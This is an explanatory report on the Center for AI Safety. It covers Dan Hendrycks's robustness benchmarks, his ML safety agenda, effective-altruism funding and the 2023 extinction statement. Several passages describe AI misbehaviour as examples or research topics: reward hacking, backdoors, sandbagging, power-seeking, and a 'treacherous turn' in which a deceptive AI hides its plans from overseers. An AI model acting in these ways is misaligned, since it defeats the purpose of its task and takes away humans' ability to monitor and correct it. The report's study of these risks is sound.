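# The Center for AI Safety: from machine learning safety research to advocacy on catastrophic risk

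## What is the Center for AI Safety, and what did "AI safety" mean when it was founded?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco. It researches the dangers of artificial intelligence, trains and equips other researchers, and tries to persuade governments and companies to act. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, founded it in 2022 with Oliver Zhang. Specialists knew Hendrycks for his benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, and for his work on robustness, meaning how well a model keeps working on unusual or deliberately hostile inputs. CAIS reached a far wider audience on 30 May 2023, when it published the Statement on AI Risk (the Statement), a single sentence that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A separate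 lobbying organisation and a fight over a California bill followed.

Whether CAIS changed its aim in those years, or only its audience and activities, depends partly on what "AI safety" meant when Hendrycks and Zhang chose the name. By 2022 the phrase had two established meanings. Some people used it to mean preventing accidents in machine learning systems, and others used it to mean keeping superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

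### Extinction and accidents

The worry about extinction is the older of the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began writing about the dangers of AI in 2001. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk (x-risk) as one where a bad outcome would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 doctoral thesis, describes Yudkowsky as an early populariser of the idea and Bostrom as the writer who gave it credibility, above all through his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

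They argue, roughly, that as AI systems grow more capable, they will pursue longer-range goals with less human supervision. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so some of those goals will differ from ours. Almost any long-range goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to acquire them at our expense, and if it is much cleverer than we are, we may be unable to stop it. Yudkowsky draws the bleakest conclusion. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, he believes that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction. Many AI researchers thought it was premature to worry about this. Andrew Ng, a prominent one, compared it in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

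Early writers on these questions mostly used the names "Friendly AI" and "machine ethics". The phrase "safe AI" appeared as early as 1995, but "AI safety" spread after 2011, when the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presented a paper on "AI safety engineering" at a conference. Five years later, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), most top researchers in the field had accepted "AI safety" as its name.

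The accident meaning comes from machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or from trial and error. The paper usually cited for it is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It defined accidents as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that can result from a badly designed AI system, and noted that public discussion often called reducing accident risk "AI safety". It used the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot and grouped the robot's possible failures by the point at which the designer's intention was lost.

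- The designer writes down the wrong goal. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route (a negative side effect), or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean (reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose).
- The designer knows the right goal but cannot afford to check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a dropped phone, yet it can't ask the office staff about every object. Amodei and colleagues named this problem scalable oversight.
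- The goal is right and the robot's experience is poor. It tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (a failure of safe exploration), or carries its office habits onto a factory floor (a failure of robustness to distributional shift, that is, to conditions unlike those of its training).

Work on these problems is ordinary engineering, in which fixes often create new problems. To protect the vase, a designer might deduct reward in proportion to the distance between the room's current state and its starting state, written d(s_i, s_0). A robot under that rule would resist every change in the room, including changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would be if the robot had stood still. That works better, but suddenly stopping can be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

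Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out superintelligence. They wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. But they expected the same problems to matter more as AI grew more capable and took on more important work. Dario Amodei, the first author, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and signed the Statement.

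The two meanings overlapped from early on, and some writers switched between them without noticing. One section of *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI safety as the study of long-term risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks), but takes its five research problems from the accident paper, including the vase example.

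Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, hold that the narrow reading of "AI safety", as the prevention of catastrophe, is as old as the phrase. Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher, had been a fellow at CAIS in 2023. They would prefer a broad definition that covers any harm from AI, and they complain that people in the field profess the broad definition but work with the narrow one. Their evidence is largely how researchers and organisations, including MIRI, describe the field. This shows that the narrow reading was common among people who worried about catastrophe, but not how many ordinary machine learning researchers shared it.

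The technical literature of the period suggests otherwise. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes in its preface that no technical research agenda known to its authors discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. There was already a large volume of thinking on the subject, but much of it was informal, non-technical or framed in other terms. These findings fit together if researchers motivated by existential risk often said so in essays and conversation, while their published agendas discussed accidents. A test of whether a model recognises unfamiliar inputs is useful both to an engineer worried about car crashes and to one worried about the end of humanity, and the resulting paper may look the same, so it takes some care to tell what Hendrycks's early papers were for.

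In this report, ML safety means research that makes machine learning systems more reliable and controllable, whatever the researcher's motive. Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war, including but not limited to extinction. The catastrophe-focused camp is the people and groups mainly concerned with catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI.

The remaining term, AI ethics, refers to a camp whose main concern is harm that AI does now, through discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of labour. Its members draw on law, sociology and critical theory as well as computer science. Where an ML safety researcher sees a badly specified goal, they tend to see a social system that encodes and spreads old inequities, and they ask whose values the goal represented. Many of them object that talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people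 whom AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers within the same group. They counted both accident work and extinction work as "safety", so their figure measures the separation between safety and ethics, but not between the two kinds of safety.

### What CAIS does

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI, a term about as broad as "catastrophic risk." On its *About us* page, it divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy.

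The center lists its research areas as finding and removing dangerous behaviour in AI systems, studying deception, training systems to behave morally, and improving their reliability and security. Several of these would have fit in the 2016 paper on accidents.

Field-building means increasing the number of people who do safety research. CAIS runs courses, competitions, workshops and fellowships, including one for philosophers. It also lends out computing power, because few researchers outside the big companies can afford to experiment on large models. Its *Compute Cluster* has 80 A100 GPUs, specialised Nvidia chips that outside ML safety researchers can use for free. CAIS reports that about 100 researchers have used the cluster, 300 students have taken its technical training and its programmes have produced 170 research papers. These figures don't show how much safer any AI system became.

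The Center for AI Safety's advocacy covers public awareness, technical advice to governments and advice to company leaders. The center describes itself on its home page as a "research and field-building nonprofit", without mentioning advocacy, but the mission statement just below includes "advocating for safety standards".

Its advocacy has since become more pointed. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while using a reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The signatories come from camps that usually disagree about AI. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research; and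 Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that CAIS organised the statement. CAIS wrote in its own release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it "joined" the coalition. Both accounts could be true, since an organiser can also be a signatory, but they differ on how far the campaign was CAIS's own.

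### Money, effective altruism and legal form

*Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, Scharfenberg's July 2023 profile in the *Boston Globe*, describes CAIS as a year-old organization in San Francisco that had received its first serious funding only a few months earlier. Its primary funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making charity with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good for the most people. Many of them have come to put great weight on the trillions of people who might live in the future, and therefore on preventing extinction.

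Hendrycks told Scharfenberg that he was never an adherent of effective altruism. He grew up in an evangelical family in Marshfield, Missouri, and said religion made moral concerns central to his life and prepared him for the idea that things could go very wrong for humanity. He also said that he turned to AI safety as an undergraduate at the University of Chicago partly because of 80,000 Hours, a careers programme associated with the movement. He thinks AI safety can be separate from effective altruism, and that it already is.

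The denial is plausible, and nothing in the profile contradicts it, though by 2023 Hendrycks had a reason to distance himself from the movement because Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its most prominent followers, had been exposed as a fraud. The grants suggest that Open Philanthropy thought CAIS would serve its purposes, but they are weaker evidence of what Hendrycks himself believed.

There are two organisations because of US tax law. Section 501(c) of the tax code exempts several kinds of nonprofit from federal income tax, and paragraph 3 covers charities, including educational and scientific ones. Donors to a 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the charity may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, generally can't offer donors the deduction, but it may lobby as much as it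 likes for its cause. It may also do some election campaigning, so long as campaigning isn't its main activity.

Lobbying in this sense means pressing for or against particular legislation. A charity is free to publish research, educate the public and warn about a danger, and the Statement named no bill, but sponsoring a bill is lobbying. The Center for AI Safety (2025) says in its website's terms of use that it is a 501(c)(3). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Action Fund), founded in July 2023, is a 501(c)(4), which CAIS calls a "sister organization" in a job advert on the site Jobera. The Action Fund's existence therefore shows that its founders wanted to influence legislation, but it doesn't by itself show that the charity had given up research to do so.

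### Timeline

- June 2016: Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- 2021: Hendrycks and three co-authors publish *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda.
- 2022: Hendrycks and Zhang found CAIS.
- 30 May 2023: CAIS publishes the Statement.
- June 2023: Hendrycks and two CAIS colleagues publish *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.
- July 2023: the Action Fund begins work as a separate lobbying organisation.
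- July 2023: xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announces Hendrycks as an adviser.
- February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, with the Action Fund among its sponsors.
- July 2024: Hendrycks gives up his equity in Gray Swan AI, an AI safety and security company.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- November 2024: Hendrycks becomes an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.
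- 5 March 2025: Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang publish *Superintelligence Strategy*.
- 28 September 2026: CAIS releases *CheatBench*, a measure of reward gaming in AI agents.
- 18 November 2026: CAIS signs *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

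## Was the early research already aimed at preventing extinction?

Hendrycks's best-known papers from before 2023 are about degraded photographs, exam questions and everyday moral judgements. Most of them show no sign of concern about human extinction. In 2022, however, Hendrycks and a collaborator, Thomas Woodside, wrote that Hendrycks had gone into AI to reduce existential risk. They also explained that a research agenda he had led the year before contained little about that risk because much of its academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of it.

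### Five tests

The earliest of the papers, from 2016, concerns neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights. A network trained to read handwritten digits will sort any image into one of the ten digits, even a picture of a shoe, and attach a probability to its choice. Hendrycks, then an undergraduate, and Kevin Gimpel, a researcher in Chicago, reported that such a network could be 91% confident in its answer when shown random static.

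Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating an input as suspect when the highest probability the network gives to any answer is low. They scored this method by AUROC, the chance that a detector will rate a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The method beat guessing on images, text and speech, because the networks were overconfident about everything but usually a little less so about unfamiliar inputs. Researchers call the task of spotting such inputs out-of-distribution detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered their method as a baseline for other researchers to beat.

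In 2019 Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a test of how well image classifiers cope with damaged pictures. They took the test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that researchers had long used to compare classifiers, and degraded them in fifteen ways, including static, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, they added up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divided the sum by the same sum for AlexNet, a famous network from 2012. The final score is the average of the fifteen ratios. Classifiers had become far more accurate on clean photographs since 2012, but the extra errors that damage caused had barely shrunk.

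ETHICS (2020) is a collection of more than 130,000 short written scenarios with human moral judgements attached. In one part, the model judges whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable. In another, it judges which of two versions of an event would be more pleasant for the person concerned. The score depends on how often the model agrees with the human judgements. Andrew Critch, one of the seven authors, also co-wrote *ARCHES*, the 2020 agenda on human existential safety, so at least one person on the project was thinking about extinction at the time.

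The other two tests measure knowledge and reasoning. MMLU (2020) contains nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, scored 43.9%, and its confidence was a poor predictor of whether its answers were right. MATH (2021) has 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, and a model earns a point only if its final answer matches the correct one. The best model that Hendrycks and his co-authors tested scored 6.9%.

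The out-of-distribution baseline and ImageNet-C are clearly ML safety research, since both measure how a system performs in conditions unlike those of its training. MMLU and MATH are harder to place. AI companies soon quoted scores on both when they launched new models, as evidence of the models' ability. Someone worried about extinction might want such tests, because it's hard to prepare for what AI will be able to do without measuring what it can do now, but someone with no interest in safety might want them just as much.

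### The 2021 agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) set out what the field should work on next. Hendrycks wrote it with Nicholas Carlini of Google, an expert on how attackers fool AI systems, and with John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, who had both co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The four described their paper as a revised and expanded collection of such problems, with five years of hindsight.

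"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defined ML safety as machine learning research aimed at making the technology's adoption more beneficial, with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are the many events that are individually rare but can do enormous damage. The definition covers much more than extinction, though it clearly leans towards future and extreme risks.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued for starting safety research before systems become more dangerous. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that people make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The Internet's designers built it without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fixed the problem. Ordinary software engineering won't be enough to make neural networks safe, because nobody writes the rules they follow or can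 easily find the part that caused an error.

Competition makes matters worse. Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors and pressured inspectors, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Governments usually impose strict safety rules only after such a disaster, and even then lobbying or the fear of falling behind another country can get in the way. So the belief that companies and regulators would not make AI safe on their own, which later mattered a great deal to CAIS, already appears in the 2021 paper. The paper's remedy was a larger community of safety researchers, who could make safety cheaper for companies and give regulators ready-made measures to require.

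The agenda has four parts. One is robustness, the ability to withstand hazards. The everyday example is a self-driving car, which must recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden behind a branch, but ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down or that is printed on a shirt. Each of these situations is rare, but there are a great many of them, and a mistake can kill. The financial example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and then to each other, wiping about a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes.

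Monitoring means spotting hazards. It includes flagging unusual inputs, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had done, and calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its success rate. When a calibrated model forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Monitoring also includes searching for backdoors. For example, an attacker might secretly train a face-recognition lock to admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery, while the lock otherwise works perfectly.

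Alignment means giving a system the right goal and getting it to pursue that goal. The usual difficulty is reward hacking, because people can measure only a stand-in for what they want. According to one story, the governor of Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, and citizens bred cobras to collect it. In a boat-racing game, an AI player found it could score highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

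The fourth part, which Hendrycks and colleagues call external or systemic safety, concerns the world around the model. They suggested using machine learning to defend computers against hackers and to help political leaders make better forecasts in a crisis. To support the second idea, they pointed to the Cold War, when misunderstandings between governments brought humanity close to catastrophe several times even though nuclear weapons were reliable.

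The paper does not discuss existential risk by name, but the idea appears in its appendix, where Hendrycks and colleagues rated the importance of twelve research problems from one to three dots. A problem earned one dot if progress on it would reduce the risk of catastrophes, two if it would directly reduce the risk of potential "permanent catastrophes", and three if those catastrophes were among the more plausible ones. All twelve got at least two dots, and five got three: anomaly detection, honest and calibrated outputs, hidden functions in models, learning human values, and the gaming of stand-in goals.

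A permanent catastrophe is very close to what Bostrom meant by an existential risk in 2002. So the four authors, writing for an academic audience, did rank their problems partly by how much solving each would help prevent such a catastrophe. The ranking is on the last pages, in a table they called a rough sketch.

The same appendix briefly outlines a strategy of training people who can put safety measures into advanced systems, building a research community, establishing standards, and forming partnerships between universities, industry and government. A year later Hendrycks and Zhang founded CAIS, whose field-building and advocacy fit that strategy fairly well.

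### What Hendrycks told effective altruists

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Hendrycks and Woodside published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, includes a short biography of Hendrycks. According to the biography, Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, advised him at university to go into AI to reduce existential risk. Hendrycks did so instead of becoming a financial trader and giving away his earnings. He first spent a week improving neural networks in general, to earn the freedom to choose his own topics. That week he created GELU, a mathematical function later used in many large language models. He then moved to research relevant to safety.

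Choosing between AI safety and earning money to give away is a way of thinking about a career that is very typical of effective altruism, though it doesn't contradict his later denial that he was ever an adherent.

The series also explains why somebody worried about extinction would spend years making tests. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that much of the existing work on extinction was too mathematical and speculative to make progress. Work at the AI companies was more concrete, but they thought it often also made AI more powerful. In their view, ordinary machine learning researchers had the best record of solving technical problems. These researchers break a distant goal into small tasks, measure how well they do on each one and submit the results to anonymous reviewers. If the field works this way, a good benchmark can draw hundreds of people to a problem that matters for extinction, whatever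 their reasons for working on it.

The fifth post revisits the research areas of the 2021 agenda, with a few additions, and explains why each matters for existential risk. Like the 2021 appendix, it rates the areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Woodside claimed that the reasons together made a good case, but didn't claim that any one of them was decisive.

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues made a case for honest AI that a hospital could accept without holding any view about human extinction. People who supervise a model need to know when to trust it and when to overrule it, and the language models of the time made that difficult. These models made up fluent explanations and gave different ones when asked again. Larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often, and models sometimes gave worse answers than they were able to. If a model asserted only what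 it believed, its supervisors would have a more accurate picture of what it knew.

In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside began with the "treacherous turn", the catastrophe-focused camp's term for a scenario in which an AI system capable of strategic deception hides its plans while humans can still stop it and carries them out once they can't. A lie detector for AI could expose the plan in advance. Better still, developers could make a model honest by design, so that its operators could ask what it intended to do. The 2021 reason about human monitors appears later in the same entry, in almost the same words, as one of several other motivations.

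The contrast is smaller when the 2021 paper is read in full. A few pages after the passage on honesty, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that advanced AI agents might learn to deceive, without any malice, because deception helps them win human approval. They cited digital organisms that "played dead" when they detected monitoring during an experiment, and cars that Volkswagen built to cheat emissions tests. They also wrote that research on honesty could help against such deception. The academic version does not describe a deceptive AI taking permanent control.

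But the research did change somewhat along with the reason for it. The 2021 paper recommends making models honest and truthful, and suggests training them not to state falsehoods. By 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside wanted honesty alone, because a truthful model has to be right, and the easiest way to make a model right more often is to make it more capable, which they regarded as a risk in itself.

### Capabilities externalities

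Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) turned this worry into a general method in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Mantas Mazeika, then at the University of Illinois, had co-written several of the earlier papers. This time they used the word "existential" throughout and wrote largely for mainstream machine learning researchers, hoping to make discussion of existential risk normal among them.

They began with a formula from ordinary safety engineering, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. A chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), being further from a town (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Three of the areas from 2021 match these factors. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. The formula sometimes divides the product by a fourth term, the ability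 to cope afterwards. If humans lose control of a powerful AI system, that ability may be zero, which would make the risk infinite.

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied similar reasoning to reliability, which engineers count in nines. If a system succeeds with probability p, it has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. For most products, one more nine eventually isn't worth the money. They argued that this point never comes for an extinction risk, because the failure must not happen even once. On a simple model in which the danger stays constant over time, each extra nine makes the failure ten times less likely and civilisation's expected lifetime ten times longer.

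The paper's central idea is the capabilities externality, the gain in a model's general ability that safety research causes as a side effect. Greater ability can improve safety by reducing silly mistakes, but it can also do harm, because it makes the model better at whatever it does, including deceiving people. A researcher who raises a safety score by making the model more capable therefore hasn't clearly made anybody safer.

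Suppose researchers want a classifier to detect unfamiliar photographs. To use invented numbers, say each extra point of general accuracy among ordinary classifiers tends to bring one extra point of AUROC.

| Model (invented figures) | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | AUROC on unfamiliar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A, the starting point | 76% | 80% |
| B | 76% | 86% |
| C | 82% | 86% |
| D | 79% | 89% |

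B and C both score six points higher than A on safety, but only B's gain is progress on safety, because B is no more capable than A. C is six points more accurate than A, and a classifier that accurate would normally score 86%, so the research added nothing that ordinary progress would not have brought. D's three extra points of accuracy account for three of its nine extra points of AUROC, leaving six that count as progress on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, which both B and D do. They added that more cautious researchers should try to leave capability unchanged, which only B does.

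They therefore recommended that anyone who claims to have improved safety should measure both the safety score and a standard indicator of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet. In their example, anomaly detection, the more accurate of the ordinary ImageNet classifiers were also better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improved detection without improving accuracy by much. CAIS researchers later ran the same comparison on a range of safety benchmarks.

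Hendrycks and Mazeika answered three objections they expected. The first was that safety researchers must build more capable systems in order to study the dangerous ones. They replied that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field would soon supply the capability anyway. The second was that a company with good intentions has to race ahead of its less scrupulous rivals. They doubted that anyone could reliably keep such a lead, and thought the money might do more good in safety research. CAIS's 2026 complaint against Anthropic is partly about this argument. The third was that safety work lulls people into releasing AI too early. They answered that many companies had no credible safety effort that could have this effect, but conceded that the danger could become real.

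The method depends on how well general ability is measured. A technique might leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged and still help somebody build a more capable model later. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that even the honesty research has this problem, because a lie detector might reveal knowledge that a model leaves out of its answers, and so help people get better performance from it.

Hendrycks's own record also looks mixed by this standard. Hendrycks and Mazeika described general capability in terms of accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems, which is roughly what MMLU and MATH measure. Making a test doesn't itself improve models, but a popular test gives developers a target. The best defence of making such tests is one that Hendrycks and colleagues had already given in 2021, when they recommended measuring and forecasting what models can do so that dangerous abilities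 don't come as a surprise.

### Concealment, translation or overlap

One could read all this as concealment. Hendrycks believed that AI might end humanity, suspected that his colleagues would not want to hear it, and gave them other reasons for doing the work he wanted done. Some passages in the 2022 post do sound tactical. Hendrycks and Woodside described the idea behind honest AI as "a very easy sell to the ML community". They also saw an opening in research on backdoors, which few people then associated with safety. They thought they could steer the field towards existential risk and that safety researchers could build careers in it.

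Still, the reasons Hendrycks gave academics appear to have been sincere, since he repeated several of them to an audience of effective altruists who didn't need them. In 2021 he left out part of his motive, which is much less serious than inventing a false one. Anyone could read the appendix on permanent catastrophes, and within a year of the agenda he had explained how it related to existential risk on a public website under his own name and published *X-Risk Analysis* for the same academics.

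Translation is a better description of what Hendrycks himself was doing. He put the same problems to two audiences and gave each the reasons most likely to persuade it. Academics heard about stop signs and supervisors, and effective altruists heard about treacherous turns. The 2022 posts may also have been shaped for their audience. A lifelong concern with extinction earns credibility on that forum, so a biography written for its readers may have made the path from a student's worry to a researcher's programme look tidier than it was. Still, the main facts fit with what he later told the *Boston Globe*, and the 2021 appendix is harder to explain if existential risk was an afterthought.

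However, power-averseness, which means training AI systems not to gather more power than they need, comes first in the 2022 list, with the highest possible marks for importance and neglect. In 2021, power-seeking gets only a brief mention as an unintended goal that researchers might try to detect or reduce.

The two aims also overlap in fact, not only in Hendrycks's presentation of them. In another table in the 2021 appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues marked each of the twelve problems as reducing both future risks and at least one kind of near-term risk. They were hardly neutral judges, but the overlap is easy to believe for a problem such as detecting unfamiliar inputs.

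Some people in the catastrophe-focused camp doubted that such work would do much to prevent extinction. Hendrycks and Woodside listed their objections without necessarily agreeing with them. The critics argued that detecting a rogue AI system is no use once it can't be stopped. They added that backdoors planted by researchers may look nothing like deception that a system develops on its own, and that an advanced system that knows about the lie detector may find a way around it. If these critics are right, research aimed at preventing extinction could still do little to prevent it, even if it is useful for cars and hospitals.

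The two aims differ most clearly over capability. An engineer who wants a safer car would welcome a method that makes the car's vision both more accurate and more robust. In 2019 Hendrycks co-wrote papers reporting that two training methods, already popular for improving accuracy, also made networks more robust. By 2022 he and Mazeika were citing those papers to show how closely safety and capability are entangled, and were advising safety researchers to be wary of gains in general ability. That advice makes sense only if one thinks that more capable AI may itself be dangerous. Before 2022, little in Hendrycks's published work required a choice between the two aims.

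The evidence suggests that Hendrycks himself was concerned about extinction early on, and that he pursued this concern through research that was useful for other reasons too. It doesn't show what his co-authors wanted. Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt co-authored a list of problems, a definition that stressed long-term risks and an appendix about permanent catastrophes, so they presumably thought the subject respectable. But Woodside and Hendrycks describe only Hendrycks's motive, and a security researcher can want systems that resist attack simply because people attack them. We can infer even less about the motives of the many researchers who used ImageNet-C to test whether a classifier could recognise images obscured by fog.

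## What did the 2023 Statement on AI Risk say, and how was it received?

By 2022 Hendrycks had explained his worry about extinction to effective altruists and other researchers. On 30 May 2023 CAIS brought that worry to the general public with a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it.

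### The wording

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed publishing a single sentence instead of a longer letter, so that more people could agree with it. Two months before the statement appeared, the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with extinction, had published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Many people who shared some of its worries disliked the proposed pause. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the launch announcement on the web forum LessWrong, wrote that the more a text contains, the more likely it is that somebody whose signature you want will disagree with part of it.

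The statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI but gave no probability or date, so someone who put the chance at 1% could sign alongside someone who put it at 90%. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic signatories, signed it.

The statement's most striking word is "extinction", which is surprisingly narrow for an organisation whose stated concern is "societal-scale risks". A writer for the NonZero Newsletter asked why the signatories had chosen it when AI could do great damage in less dramatic ways, such as by helping someone disable a power grid. One answer offered there was that some of them, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, seemed genuinely to fear extinction. Another was that the pause letter had already covered the less exotic dangers.

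In the short preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A professor who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and so may a colleague with the same worry. A public list of names can end that kind of silence. A milder word than "extinction" would have been less useful for this purpose, because few people were embarrassed to say that AI might cause harm.

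The phrase "from AI" leaves open how the extinction would happen. A machine might escape human control, or a person might use AI to design a virus. Hendrycks described several routes to societal-scale harm when CBS MoneyWatch asked him about the Statement. According to Bova in *Entrepreneur*, they included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, global misinformation, and such deep dependence on AI that people could not easily switch it off. It's hard to see how misinformation by itself would kill everyone.

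The signatories called the matter a "global priority", which implied that governments should act together. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks pointed out that the world had cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear war and argued for "the same level of effort" on AI. But the signatories did not say how this priority ranked against others. Krueger, who now runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, has since gone further in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026).

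The statement's comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war was useful because planning for those risks is widely accepted, but it also caused considerable confusion. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the statement and then wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had understood the statement that way, so the headlines surprised him. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the comparison made AI sound less dangerous than it was, because he believed nuclear war could not cause extinction.

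Schneier's reading is hard to reconcile with the first half of the sentence, but he reads technical documents carefully, and if he could misread 22 words, other signatories may have too.

The Statement also makes no policy demand and names no law, regulator or limit on research. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, remarked that the preamble was more than twice as long as the Statement. In the press release, Hendrycks spoke of guardrails, institutions and global action but specified none of them. In October 2025, a different group of campaigners published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, signed both. In The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, he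 described the later demand as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The heads of AI companies could sign the 2023 Statement without promising to do anything differently, whereas anyone who signed the 2025 statement had to accept at least some restriction on the industry.

### The signatories

CAIS collected the signatures, and Scharfenberg credits Hendrycks with convincing Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to sign. Staff confirmed each name by email or personal contact. They had reason to be careful, because the pause letter had at first carried some forged signatures. The checks took time, and one LessWrong commenter complained that people he had asked to sign could not find their names on the list. Someone helping with the launch replied that new names had been added since publication and that a team was working on the rest.

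The list grew to about 690 names by October 2024. CAIS labelled roughly 310 of them "AI Scientists" and nearly all the others "Other Notable Figures". It applied these labels loosely. Hassabis, Amodei and a director of marketing science at Meta are listed as scientists, and Altman is listed as a notable figure.

More than a hundred professors of AI signed at the start, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, who had shared the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig, also signed. So did more than two dozen people from OpenAI and a larger number from Google DeepMind, from chief executives to junior engineers. Meta's leaders did not sign, as CAIS pointed out in its press release, although a research scientist at Meta AI did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign either, though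 he had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

The remaining signatories are a mix of philosophers, physicists, climate scientists and public figures, including Bill Gates, a former president of Estonia, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes. Some signatories had ties to CAIS. Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Nick Laskowski were CAIS philosophy fellows that year. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, CAIS's primary funder, and Dustin Moskovitz supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. CAIS gathered names from people it could reach and persuade, so the list is good evidence that many experts took the risk of extinction seriously, but it doesn't show what proportion did.

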